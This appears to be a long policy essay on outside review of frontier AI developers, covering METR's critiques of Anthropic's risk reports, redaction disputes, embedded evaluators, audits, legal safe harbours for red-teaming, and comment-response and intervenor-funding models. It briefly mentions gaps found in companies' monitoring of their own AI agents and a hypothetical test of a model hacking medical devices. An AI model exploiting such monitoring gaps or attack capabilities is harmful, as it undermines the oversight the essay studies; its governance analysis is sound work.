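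METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes flaws in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The wording also favoured a reassuring result. For example, one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

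Five of the 16 had given higher answers at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that, on reflection, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR rated this a significant issue in its original review, but removed the issue from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

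METR (2026) concluded that the published evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private material also suggested a lower risk, but METR said it would still have needed evidence from outside the company.

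METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticized the evidence for it. The criticism matters more for a release decision, because the reassurance from months of public use isn't available before release. A panel ruling on Opus 4.6 before its release would have had little besides the survey. It could reasonably have asked the developer for better evidence without finding that the model was dangerous.

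The review was also slow. METR started on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Much of that time went on exchanging drafts, so a reviewer with a deadline could work faster, but would have less time to discover, for example, that one of 16 people hadn't answered the question.

### The August report and the missing evidence

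By August 2026, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. It had previously argued that its models did little for its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems.

METR compared the public version of that report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR published this finding on 5 November, along with a separate assessment based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff.

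The assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

METR's "twice as fast" and Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" measure different things, so the first doesn't disprove the second. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the pace of improvement with the pace in an earlier period. If that pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times the old level without the extra help from AI. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, still less than twice. METR's finding that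 the August report understated the acceleration therefore depends on its comparison with the private data, which the public can't check.

The public can't check much of the November assessment either. METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that this left the public relying on its judgement more than was ideal. The remaining evidence includes employees' estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regards such answers as very weak evidence, partly because they came from quick, informal polls. The test scores that Anthropic left in are more useful, and they also suggest that progress has nearly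 doubled.

Anthropic replied publicly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what caused the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still assessing this trade-off and promised a report with its own analysis in the coming weeks.

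This argument is serious because a list of methods that speed up AI research would be useful to every rival. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over those rivals, and outsiders can't tell which passages it removed for safety and which for business reasons. In March, METR could at least say that the hidden passages hardly mattered, but in November they mattered a great deal.

METR could still describe some of what was missing. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the assessment on uncutnews.ch, includes METR's statement that it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. The assessment also has a table listing important evidence and showing what METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic could go further by letting a second reviewer read all 100 pages and say publicly whether it agrees with METR, which would give the public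 another opinion without giving competitors the road map.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, despite the redactions, that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. This was her own judgement from reading the assessment and the policy rather than a formal finding.

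### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews. It never did, and the only edit it obtained made the description of one minor issue in the March review vaguer. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had failed to appear. Even so, METR wanted the company to have the right only to redact reviews, not to block them.

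In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication in the negotiations that followed, as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. One of the sources said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

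Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them in public without revealing the redacted information.

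The November assessment had started in August, so these terms did not govern it, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Under the October terms, Anthropic can redact only certain categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. The causes of a research speedup don't clearly fall into any of these categories. The first reports from the six employees should show whether Anthropic applies the categories narrowly or interprets "architecture" broadly enough to redact most of the important information.

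Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators keep permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave. The number of people involved is also different. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the announcement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both may be right. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but if they publish nothing on a subject, that doesn't mean they found no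 problems with it.

### Access at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has promised embedded evaluators as well, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving them employee-like access. METR's access there has so far been narrower. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. A checklist takes little time or effort, but the reviewer has to trust the answers, whereas an evaluator with a company laptop can check some of them.

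OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't seek to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. However, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which also draws on Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face hack, as well as removing non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. Emphasis still matters in a safety report, because a legislator may see a finding in the opening paragraph but probably won't see it on page 30.

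Google has given METR access too, but less is known about it. In early 2026, Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot that examined the risks of AI agents the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it discloses, no company redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, but none devoted to a Google risk report. Google is not known to have given any outside reviewer the access that METR now has at Anthropic.

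METR and other outside testers have also found gaps in the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents in 2026, although it believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information. But some of the precautions under discussion in October would weaken the reviews. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which could make staff less candid. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but make it harder for the same people to compare developers.

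### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer also needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

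Korbak says OpenAI's stated objection was to how the communication with METR was handled, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes briefing METR can still tell it more than company policy allows, and a company can enforce a confidentiality policy more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge between the two accounts.

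The dismissals may make reviews harder whichever account is right. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who isn't sure what they may share will probably tell a reviewer less than the rules allow. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. On 14 October, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff. A written list of what employees may tell a reviewer would also help, and it would protect the company if someone did leak its secrets.

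### Who chooses the reviewer, and who may edit?

In every arrangement so far, the developer has picked its reviewer or agreed to let it in. Editing rights vary much more.

| Review | Could the developer block publication? | What could it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's March and May 2026 reviews of Anthropic | Yes, but it didn't | Sensitive information |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Not the overall conclusions | Any non-public information |
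| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio's review of Anthropic's August report | Yes | Anything, since it needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI's stated practice | OpenAI says it does not seek approval of the full text | Confidential information |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gives reviewers three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators study narrow questions and need permission to publish. Reviewers in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, and METR is the only reviewer in the top tier. Anthropic says it needs approval rights over what new evaluators publish while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. Some caution with newcomers is fair, since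 they might misread a test or reveal something dangerous about a pathogen. But a reviewer that hopes to move up a tier has a reason not to upset Anthropic, which decides who moves up.

METR is good evidence that a reviewer can embarrass the developer that chose it. METR told the public that Anthropic had miscounted a survey and understated how fast its research was accelerating. It does not accept payment from the companies, though it acknowledges that they provide access and tokens (the units in which developers measure and sell model use). But Anthropic knew METR's reputation when choosing it, and a developer with more to hide could choose a less critical reviewer.

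Someone other than the developer could choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it had not done so for the August one. Having the trust pick the reviewer each time would be a small improvement. A regulator that assigned reviewers from an approved list would be more independent still, provided developers had no say in who was on it.

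### Audits that the law requires or companies have promised

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. They have a clear advantage over voluntary reviews because a developer won't be able to skip a year when it has something to hide.

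The White House accord of September 2026 should produce results sooner, but it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what standards to apply. According to RBC-Ukraine, the accord does not clearly explain how to carry out the reviews.

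Auditors may also answer an easier question than METR does. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, as its report said, and followed its own procedure. METR asked whether such a survey could support the conclusion. If the standards require only the first kind of check, a developer could pass every audit with evidence that METR would call inadequate. A rule that auditors must publish their disagreements, including any over redactions, would help the security chief more than a certificate would.

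### Researchers nobody invited

Invited reviewers study the risks they and the developer have agreed on. Someone who worries about a different risk, such as attacks on hospital equipment, may have to test the released model without permission. She can run a downloadable model on her own computer, but she needs an account to test a model like Claude or ChatGPT, and her tests may look just like the misuse the company is trying to stop.

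*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies' terms of service deter useful research. The terms don't reliably distinguish researchers from attackers, so researchers fear that companies will suspend their accounts or sue them. The paper proposes a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension.

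US law offers only part of this. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, since that might not count as security research.

But an attacker can claim to be a researcher, and if the company decides who is genuine, it is choosing its reviewers again. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted third parties, such as universities, vouch for researchers instead. A hospital association could vouch for the security chief. She could register her tests in advance, run them only against her own equipment, and report any serious flaw to the developer before publishing it. The developer could still block a request too dangerous to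 answer, but it would have to leave her account open.

By October 2026, more than 200 academics and researchers had signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by AI companies. Companies could provide that protection most quickly by promising it, but a company could withdraw its promise after an embarrassing finding. Researchers would be safer with a law that defined good faith and let a court decide whether they had met that standard.

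## What counts as an answer to an objection?

When a researcher publishes a flaw in a developer's evidence, the developer can say nothing. But a US agency writing a binding rule has a duty to respond, meaning it must legally answer significant objections with reasons. A court can set the rule aside if the agency ignores one.

### How the duty works

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency only to consider the comments and publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Judges developed the duty to respond to comments from that text, mostly in the 1970s.

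In an early case, *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged federal limits on dust from new plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied on tests at a few plants but released the details only after the rule was final. It then gave no real reply to an expert's criticism of the tests. The appeals court in Washington sent the matter back to the EPA, holding that an agency can't base a rule on crucial data that only the agency has seen.

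The court also required a commenter who finds a mistake in a test to show why the mistake could have affected the result. In 1977, the same court described significant comments as those that, if true, are relevant to the decision and would require a change to the proposed rule. If an agency relied on safety tests that left out hospital equipment, the hospital security chief's objection to them would probably qualify as significant.

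The agency can group similar comments and can reject them all, but it has to connect the evidence to its choice and address obvious alternatives. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled against car safety regulators who had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulators doubted that the belts would do much good, but they hadn't explained why they didn't require airbags alone.

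*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned the EPA's reply to one objection. The agency had written a plan to reduce air pollution that drifts from 23 states into others, and had chosen the pollution controls by comparing costs and benefits across the whole group. Commenters warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out. The EPA replied that the plan would still apply to the remaining states, but didn't explain why the same controls would still make sense there. Courts then paused the agency's action against 12 of the states. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan for the challengers while the case continued, because the majority thought they would probably win on this point. The four dissenters thought that commenters had barely raised the objection and that the EPA's method didn't depend on the number of states.

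Winning such a case often gets the objector a better explanation instead of a different rule. After the EPA answered the cement makers' criticism, the court upheld its standards in 1975. Caputo points out that when judges do examine the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it is plausible rather than correct. He also lists "defensive documentation" among the system's drawbacks, since officials who expect a lawsuit write for the judge. A 200-page answer can therefore satisfy a court but be useless to the objector.

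### Why most AI consultations create no such duty

The duty to answer comments applies to notice-and-comment rulemaking. AI policy usually relies on requests for comment, in which an agency asks for information before it has proposed a rule and may never propose one. NTIA's 2024 consultation on downloadable models ended in a report to the White House. The report was not binding, so there was no rule for a court to set aside, and NTIA was free to leave any comment unanswered.

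The Act also exempts general statements of policy and guidance on how an agency interprets existing law. It doesn't cover executive orders at all, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency". The White House therefore didn't have to take or answer comments before it set up its review of AI models.

Companies have no such duty either, since the Act binds only federal agencies. California's SB 53 comes closest to imposing one, by requiring a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its safety framework. The justification doesn't have to mention anyone's objection, and a developer that ignores a request and changes nothing doesn't have to explain why.

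### Comment tables and "comply or explain"

Some organisations put their answers in a table, which makes a missing answer easy to spot. The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for EU banks, lists the comments it received on a draft, its analysis of them and any resulting amendments. Committees that write international technical standards use a similar form, with a last column for their decision on each comment. But a committee can write just "noted" in that column, and the commenter then learns only that someone read her comment.

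Under a "comply or explain" rule, the decision-maker must either follow a recommendation or give reasons for refusing. UK-listed companies have reported this way on their corporate governance since the 1990s. A closer model for AI is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can't make rules, but when it sends the transport secretary a safety recommendation, the secretary must say within 90 days whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for a refusal. The board then publicly classifies the response as acceptable or unacceptable. This last step is valuable because someone other than the secretary judges whether the answer was good enough.

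### Meta's replies to its Oversight Board

Meta has published replies to hundreds of outside recommendations, though they concern social media rather than the safety of AI models. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, makes binding decisions on whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules. Meta can refuse these recommendations but must reply publicly within 60 days. In a June 2026 case described in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, the Board ordered Meta to take down a sexualised deepfake, but it could only recommend that Meta treat all such videos as non-consensual by default.

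According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had committed to implementing 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, or to exploring whether it could. The second half of that promise is easy to keep. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives a stricter count of its 317 recommendations, as of 18 August 2025:

| Status | Recommendations |
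|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 |

The rows add up to 315, and the report doesn't account for the other two recommendations. By this count, Meta had demonstrably carried out 19% of the recommendations in full and another 15% in part. The number carried out in full had risen by 15 since the previous annual report, and some changes take years, so the share may keep growing. But the Board's headline figure is 74%, because it includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*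 reported this as Meta having "implemented" about 75% of the recommendations.

Meta also publishes a log that lists each recommendation, the company's earlier and current commitments, the status of the work and an explanation. Many entries include the Board's test for whether the recommendation has been implemented. In the log for the second half of 2025, four of the transparency recommendations that Meta marked "Complete" have such a test, but none of Meta's explanations for them shows that the company met it.

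For example, the Board wanted researchers who had lost access to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, to get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board would count this as done when Meta supplied a list of those researchers and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta replied that it had launched a new application portal and wouldn't share the list, for privacy reasons. Meta could have published the waiting times without names. For another recommendation, the test was a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said the replacement let them continue their work. Meta mentioned user feedback and a list of product updates, but no survey.

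"Complete" in these entries means that Meta has stopped working on the recommendation or reporting on it. Meta does say, next to that word, that it was implementing the recommendation only in part. The log is still useful because anyone can compare Meta's reply with the Board's test. Without that test, the new portal might have looked like a full answer.

The Board verifies the results, but it depends on Meta for much of the data. It can check some things itself. For example, after Meta relaxed its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the Board's own team used Meta's research library and found that daily use of the word among widely viewed posts had increased by 19.5%. Meta also funds the Board through a trust. Meta can't take back the money in the trust, but it decides whether to add more.

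Meta has still changed some of its practices after advice from its Oversight Board. It began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024, after a Board recommendation in a case about an altered video of President Biden. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company now notifies nearly all users whose content it restricts under local law, and credits the Board's guidance for more specific notices. Meta might have made some of these changes anyway, but outsiders can at least examine the Board's recommendations and Meta's replies.

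### One objection, two answers

A response log for AI would be a public record of each objection, the answer, the reason and any resulting change. Suppose the security chief challenges a risk report's claim that hospitals are safe from attack, because the developer tested only office networks and no medical devices. She asks for a new test and 30 days' notice before the release. The developer could answer in either of these invented ways:

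| | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accepted in part | "Complete" |
| Reason | The tests left out medical devices, so they didn't support the claim about hospitals | The model went through extensive testing in a range of environments |
| Evidence | In a new test with the safeguards on, the model helped break into 3 of 20 older devices | A link to the original risk report |
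| Change | Only verified users get the hacking features until a fix passes the same test; the developer has corrected the report | "Continued engagement" with the health sector |
| Refused | 30 days' notice for the general release, because without the hacking features the model broke into none of the devices | Not mentioned |
| Who answered, and when | The named head of safeguards, four days before release | "The safety team", three weeks after release |

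Everything in the evasive answer could be true, but the security chief still wouldn't know whether the developer had tested a single infusion pump. She can dispute the good answer. With only 20 devices tested, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so she might ask for a larger test. She also knows whom to ask. Caputo treats knowing who is responsible for a decision as a requirement of accountability, separate from understanding the decision.

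A good answer could also reject her objection entirely. The developer might reply that it had tested 200 medical devices, that the model broke into none of them, and that an independent reviewer had read the results. If naming the devices would help attackers, the developer could leave the names out of the public log and say so. OpenAI gave a fairly good answer of this kind when it refused to allow political messages tailored to individuals, because it identified the request and explained the harm it feared. Anthropic's revisions after METR's criticism went further, because readers could see which objections had led to changes.

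One entry could answer every hospital that raised the same point, as long as each could find its own submission in the log.

### The Participation Ledger

A logged reply to an objection can become outdated when the developer releases its next model. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (February 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger, which would turn objections into tests that developers or users of AI run again on every new version. The paper's example is an AI tool that draws designs for public spaces.

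In his example, people at a workshop notice that the tool's pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records their complaint, how others may use it, and what the participants were paid. The developers change the tool and link the change to the complaint. They also add a test with a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants helped define. The first version of the tool passes, but a later update fails.

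A "Capability Voucher" then lets an authorised representative of the community pause the image generator until the developers fix it and it passes again. The people whose test caught the problem receive "Participation Credits". Credits have no fixed value, so each organisation would have to decide what to pay for them. Mushkani suggests caps and quality checks to stop people from submitting worthless tests for money.

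In the hospital case, the security chief's objection would become a permanent test on medical devices. That would be better than a one-off reply because a developer that fixed the problem in one model could reintroduce it in the next without noticing. But the developer would have to hide part of the test from the people who train the model.

The voucher would help her much less. It works only within an organisation that has agreed to honour it or is required to by contract. Her hospital could stop its own staff from using a model that failed the test, but an attacker could still use the same model elsewhere. To delay the release itself, she would need the developer's agreement or a law.

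Mushkani has checked that a computer can store and validate sample entries in the ledger, but he doesn't report any use of it in a working public service. He also compared the ledger's requirements with the public records of four AI projects in urban planning. Only one project specified how it paid participants, and none fully documented which contributions had led to which changes. These projects had set out to involve the public, so ordinary AI development is unlikely to be better documented.

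### How an international index scores published answers

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how well 24 countries are prepared to govern advanced AI. One of the assessment's 22 indicators covers public participation, risk communication and AI education. One of the five criteria for that indicator is whether the government has published a summary of public comments or explained how it handled them.

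This standard is easy to meet because publishing a summary is enough. Canada's report on its AI strategy consultation appears to meet it, even though Canada never explained which comments changed the strategy. A country can also reach the second-highest tier without publishing a summary if it has held a consultation since 2024 and has a complaints channel that covers AI.

Nine of the 24 countries (nearly 40%) reached one of the top two tiers on this indicator. Any country that had consulted the public since 2024 and published a summary or explanation would qualify for those tiers, so at most nine had done both. The number may be lower, since some countries could have qualified through their complaints channels.

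The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) scores whether governments consult civil society groups while drafting AI policy, provide for their continuing involvement and have working arrangements for it. If a national policy is still a draft, its promises of involvement earn half marks. An index could score replies to comments in a similar way, giving half marks for a summary and full marks for an explanation of what changed.

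### Reasons written after the decision

A detailed answer can still be a justification written after the decision was made. US courts partly address this by judging an agency only on the reasons it gave when it acted. In 2020, the Supreme Court refused to consider new reasons the government gave nine months after ending a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation. But an agency that loses this way can often make the same decision again with better reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission did so in the 1940s, in the case that established the principle, and won the second time.

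An agency that prepares a false reason in advance is harder to catch. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary had said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Records showed that he had wanted the question from early on, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The challengers had those records because of the lawsuit, and an outsider who objects to an AI release usually won't have similar evidence.

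A response log would have the same weakness. Mushkani proposes linking entries so that later edits or deletions leave a trace. This would stop a developer from quietly improving its answer after an accident, but wouldn't show whether the original reason was sincere. He also acknowledges that his ledger records what developers say influenced them, and that they may leave out inconvenient contributions.

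Developers could make invented reasons harder to use by committing themselves earlier. Before testing whether a model can break into medical devices, for example, a developer could publish the result that would make it delay the release, such as the model breaking into more than one of 20 devices. If the model then broke into three and the developer released it anyway, the developer would have to explain why it had not kept to its own limit. The security chief could also object to the limit while there was still time to change it.

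## Who pays for outsiders to take part, and does the money compromise them?

The hospital security chief could object to a developer's safety limits before testing starts, but first someone has to read the documents, check the evidence and write the objection. Her hospital pays her to protect its network, which leaves little time for this work. A government, a foundation or the AI industry could fund it, but the funder may prefer some objections to others.

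Intervenor funding is money paid to outsiders so they can take part in an official proceeding. Some US states have used it in energy regulation for more than 40 years, so there is much more evidence about its effect on electricity prices than about its effect on AI.

### What an objection costs

Testifying at a hearing can be cheap. In *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings*, Boyer surveyed witnesses at US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hearings in the 1970s. Those who reported any expenses spent a median of $175. Lawyers who could follow a case to the end cost much more, because someone had to master a huge record before the final arguments. The FTC's awards to outside groups for legal fees and related costs averaged just under $50,000 per proceeding.

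Costs today are higher. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private energy, water and telephone companies, publishes outside groups' claims for payment for their work. Its *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) includes one claim for about $16,500 and another for almost $597,000.

An AI case would need computing as well as lawyers and experts. The security chief's challenge to a release might take 195 hours, which would cost $39,000 at $200 an hour. If her expert also ran 500 simulated attacks on hospital equipment at $100 each, the bill would rise to $89,000. These prices are assumptions, but few hospitals would spend that much on an objection they might lose.

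### California pays after the decision

In California, a group that represents households or small businesses can recover its costs if it made a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision. Within 30 days of the first procedural conference, the group announces that it plans to claim. It then files timesheets and invoices for its work within 60 days of the decision. A judge decides which work was useful and what hourly rate is reasonable. The utility pays and passes the cost on to its customers.

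The group doesn't have to win on every issue, but the judge can refuse to pay for work that repeated someone else's or contributed nothing. This protects customers from paying for weak arguments, and also means the group has to finance the whole case without knowing whether it will be repaid.

Payment can take a long time. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commission is supposed to decide claims within 75 days but met that deadline for only 6% of them between 2008 and 2012. One organisation calculated that it waited about 30 months on average between the start of a case and payment. Another group brought its banker to meet a commissioner to show how much strain the delays caused.

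San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which opposes the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, filed a claim for $481,535 in February 2024. The claim was still pending 17 months later, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025). At 9% interest, the low end of what some groups pay to borrow, a loan of that size would have cost about $61,000 over those months. The commission pays interest on overdue awards, but at a much lower rate.

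California's legislature wanted the programme to encourage "all groups that have a stake" in utility regulation to take part, according to the statute on Public.Law, but a few experienced organisations do much of the work. A 2013 state audit found that some groups got 90–100% of their revenue from these awards. Such a group can still criticise a utility freely, because the utility has to pay whatever the commission orders. The group has more reason to be careful about criticising the commission, which decides whether the group's work was useful.

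Paying groups for contributing to a decision also causes trouble when the case ends without one. In 2011, AT&T dropped its plan to buy T-Mobile before the commission had ruled on it. The commission paid the consumer groups anyway, and AT&T's subsidiary sued. According to Justia's summary of *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018), the court accepted that a group could earn an award by contributing to an interim order, but found that this alone didn't justify "awarding every penny" it had claimed for the whole case.

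An AI developer might likewise withdraw a model after reading the security chief's objection. Under a strict version of California's rule, she could get what she wanted and still have to pay her own expert. A programme for AI should therefore cover cases that end because the developer changes its plans.

### Canada pays in advance

Canadian law requires the Impact Assessment Agency, which reviews major projects such as mines, to have a funding programme for participants. The Government of Canada's *Details on transfer payment programs* describes "limited financial contributions" that help individuals, non-profits and Indigenous groups prepare for and take part in assessments. A committee reviews the public's applications and recommends whom to fund. Recipients don't have to show afterwards that they influenced the decision.

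The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Impact Assessment Grants and Contributions Program* (2025), carried out by outside consultants, found that the funding had increased participation, but that it was "less apparent" whether that participation was meaningful. Recipients wanted more money and fewer restrictions on its use, and some potential applicants didn't know the programme existed.

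The consultants also found that the agency's database was missing the amounts of many grants, so nobody can tell whether larger grants led to better evidence. A programme for AI could avoid this problem by publishing the amount of each grant next to the submission it paid for.

Advance payment lets groups that can't borrow take part, but choosing the recipients takes time. The Canadian agency aims to answer applications within 45 working days, or about nine weeks. An AI developer could release several models in that time. Oregon's arrangement works better for fast-moving cases because some groups qualify in advance for annual funding. A hospital association funded this way could start work the day a developer published its risk report.

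### Why the FTC's programme ended

In 1975, Congress authorized the FTC to pay people to take part in its consumer protection rulemaking. Legislators added the provision without hearings while merging the House and Senate versions of a bill, according to Reason's *Kept Critics* (1981). An applicant had to represent an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation, show that a fair decision required hearing it, and be unable to afford to take part without the money.

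By the end of January 1979, the FTC had authorised about $1.8 million for outsiders to take part in 17 proceedings. Roughly 65% of the money went to eight groups. Almost all the witnesses the funded consumer groups recruited supported the proposed rules, which made the programme easy for business groups and their allies in Congress to criticise. A newspaper columnist called the programme a "slush fund", and a senator called the recipients "kept critics".

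Boyer thought the critics were exaggerating. If companies already dominate a proceeding, money meant to restore the balance will mostly go to their opponents. The recipients also disagreed with the FTC and with each other. In a case about advertising the price of eyeglasses, one funded group warned that the proposed rule might do more harm than good, and another attacked its research. In two other cases, FTC staff later weakened their proposals while the consumer groups kept defending the original ones.

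However, the critics had a better argument about who chose the recipients. The Bureau of Consumer Protection wrote and defended the proposed rules, and for the first few years its director also approved the grants, on the advice of a committee of mostly bureau staff. Even if the director was fair, a business that opposed a rule had good reason to doubt that the choices were. The FTC later moved the programme to its general counsel's office.

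The programme was also fairly expensive to run. GAO's *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* (1979) puts the administrative cost at about $93,000 for a year in which the FTC expected to award no more than $375,000, or about $1 of administration for every $4 of grants. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also criticised the vague criteria for deciding who couldn't afford to take part.

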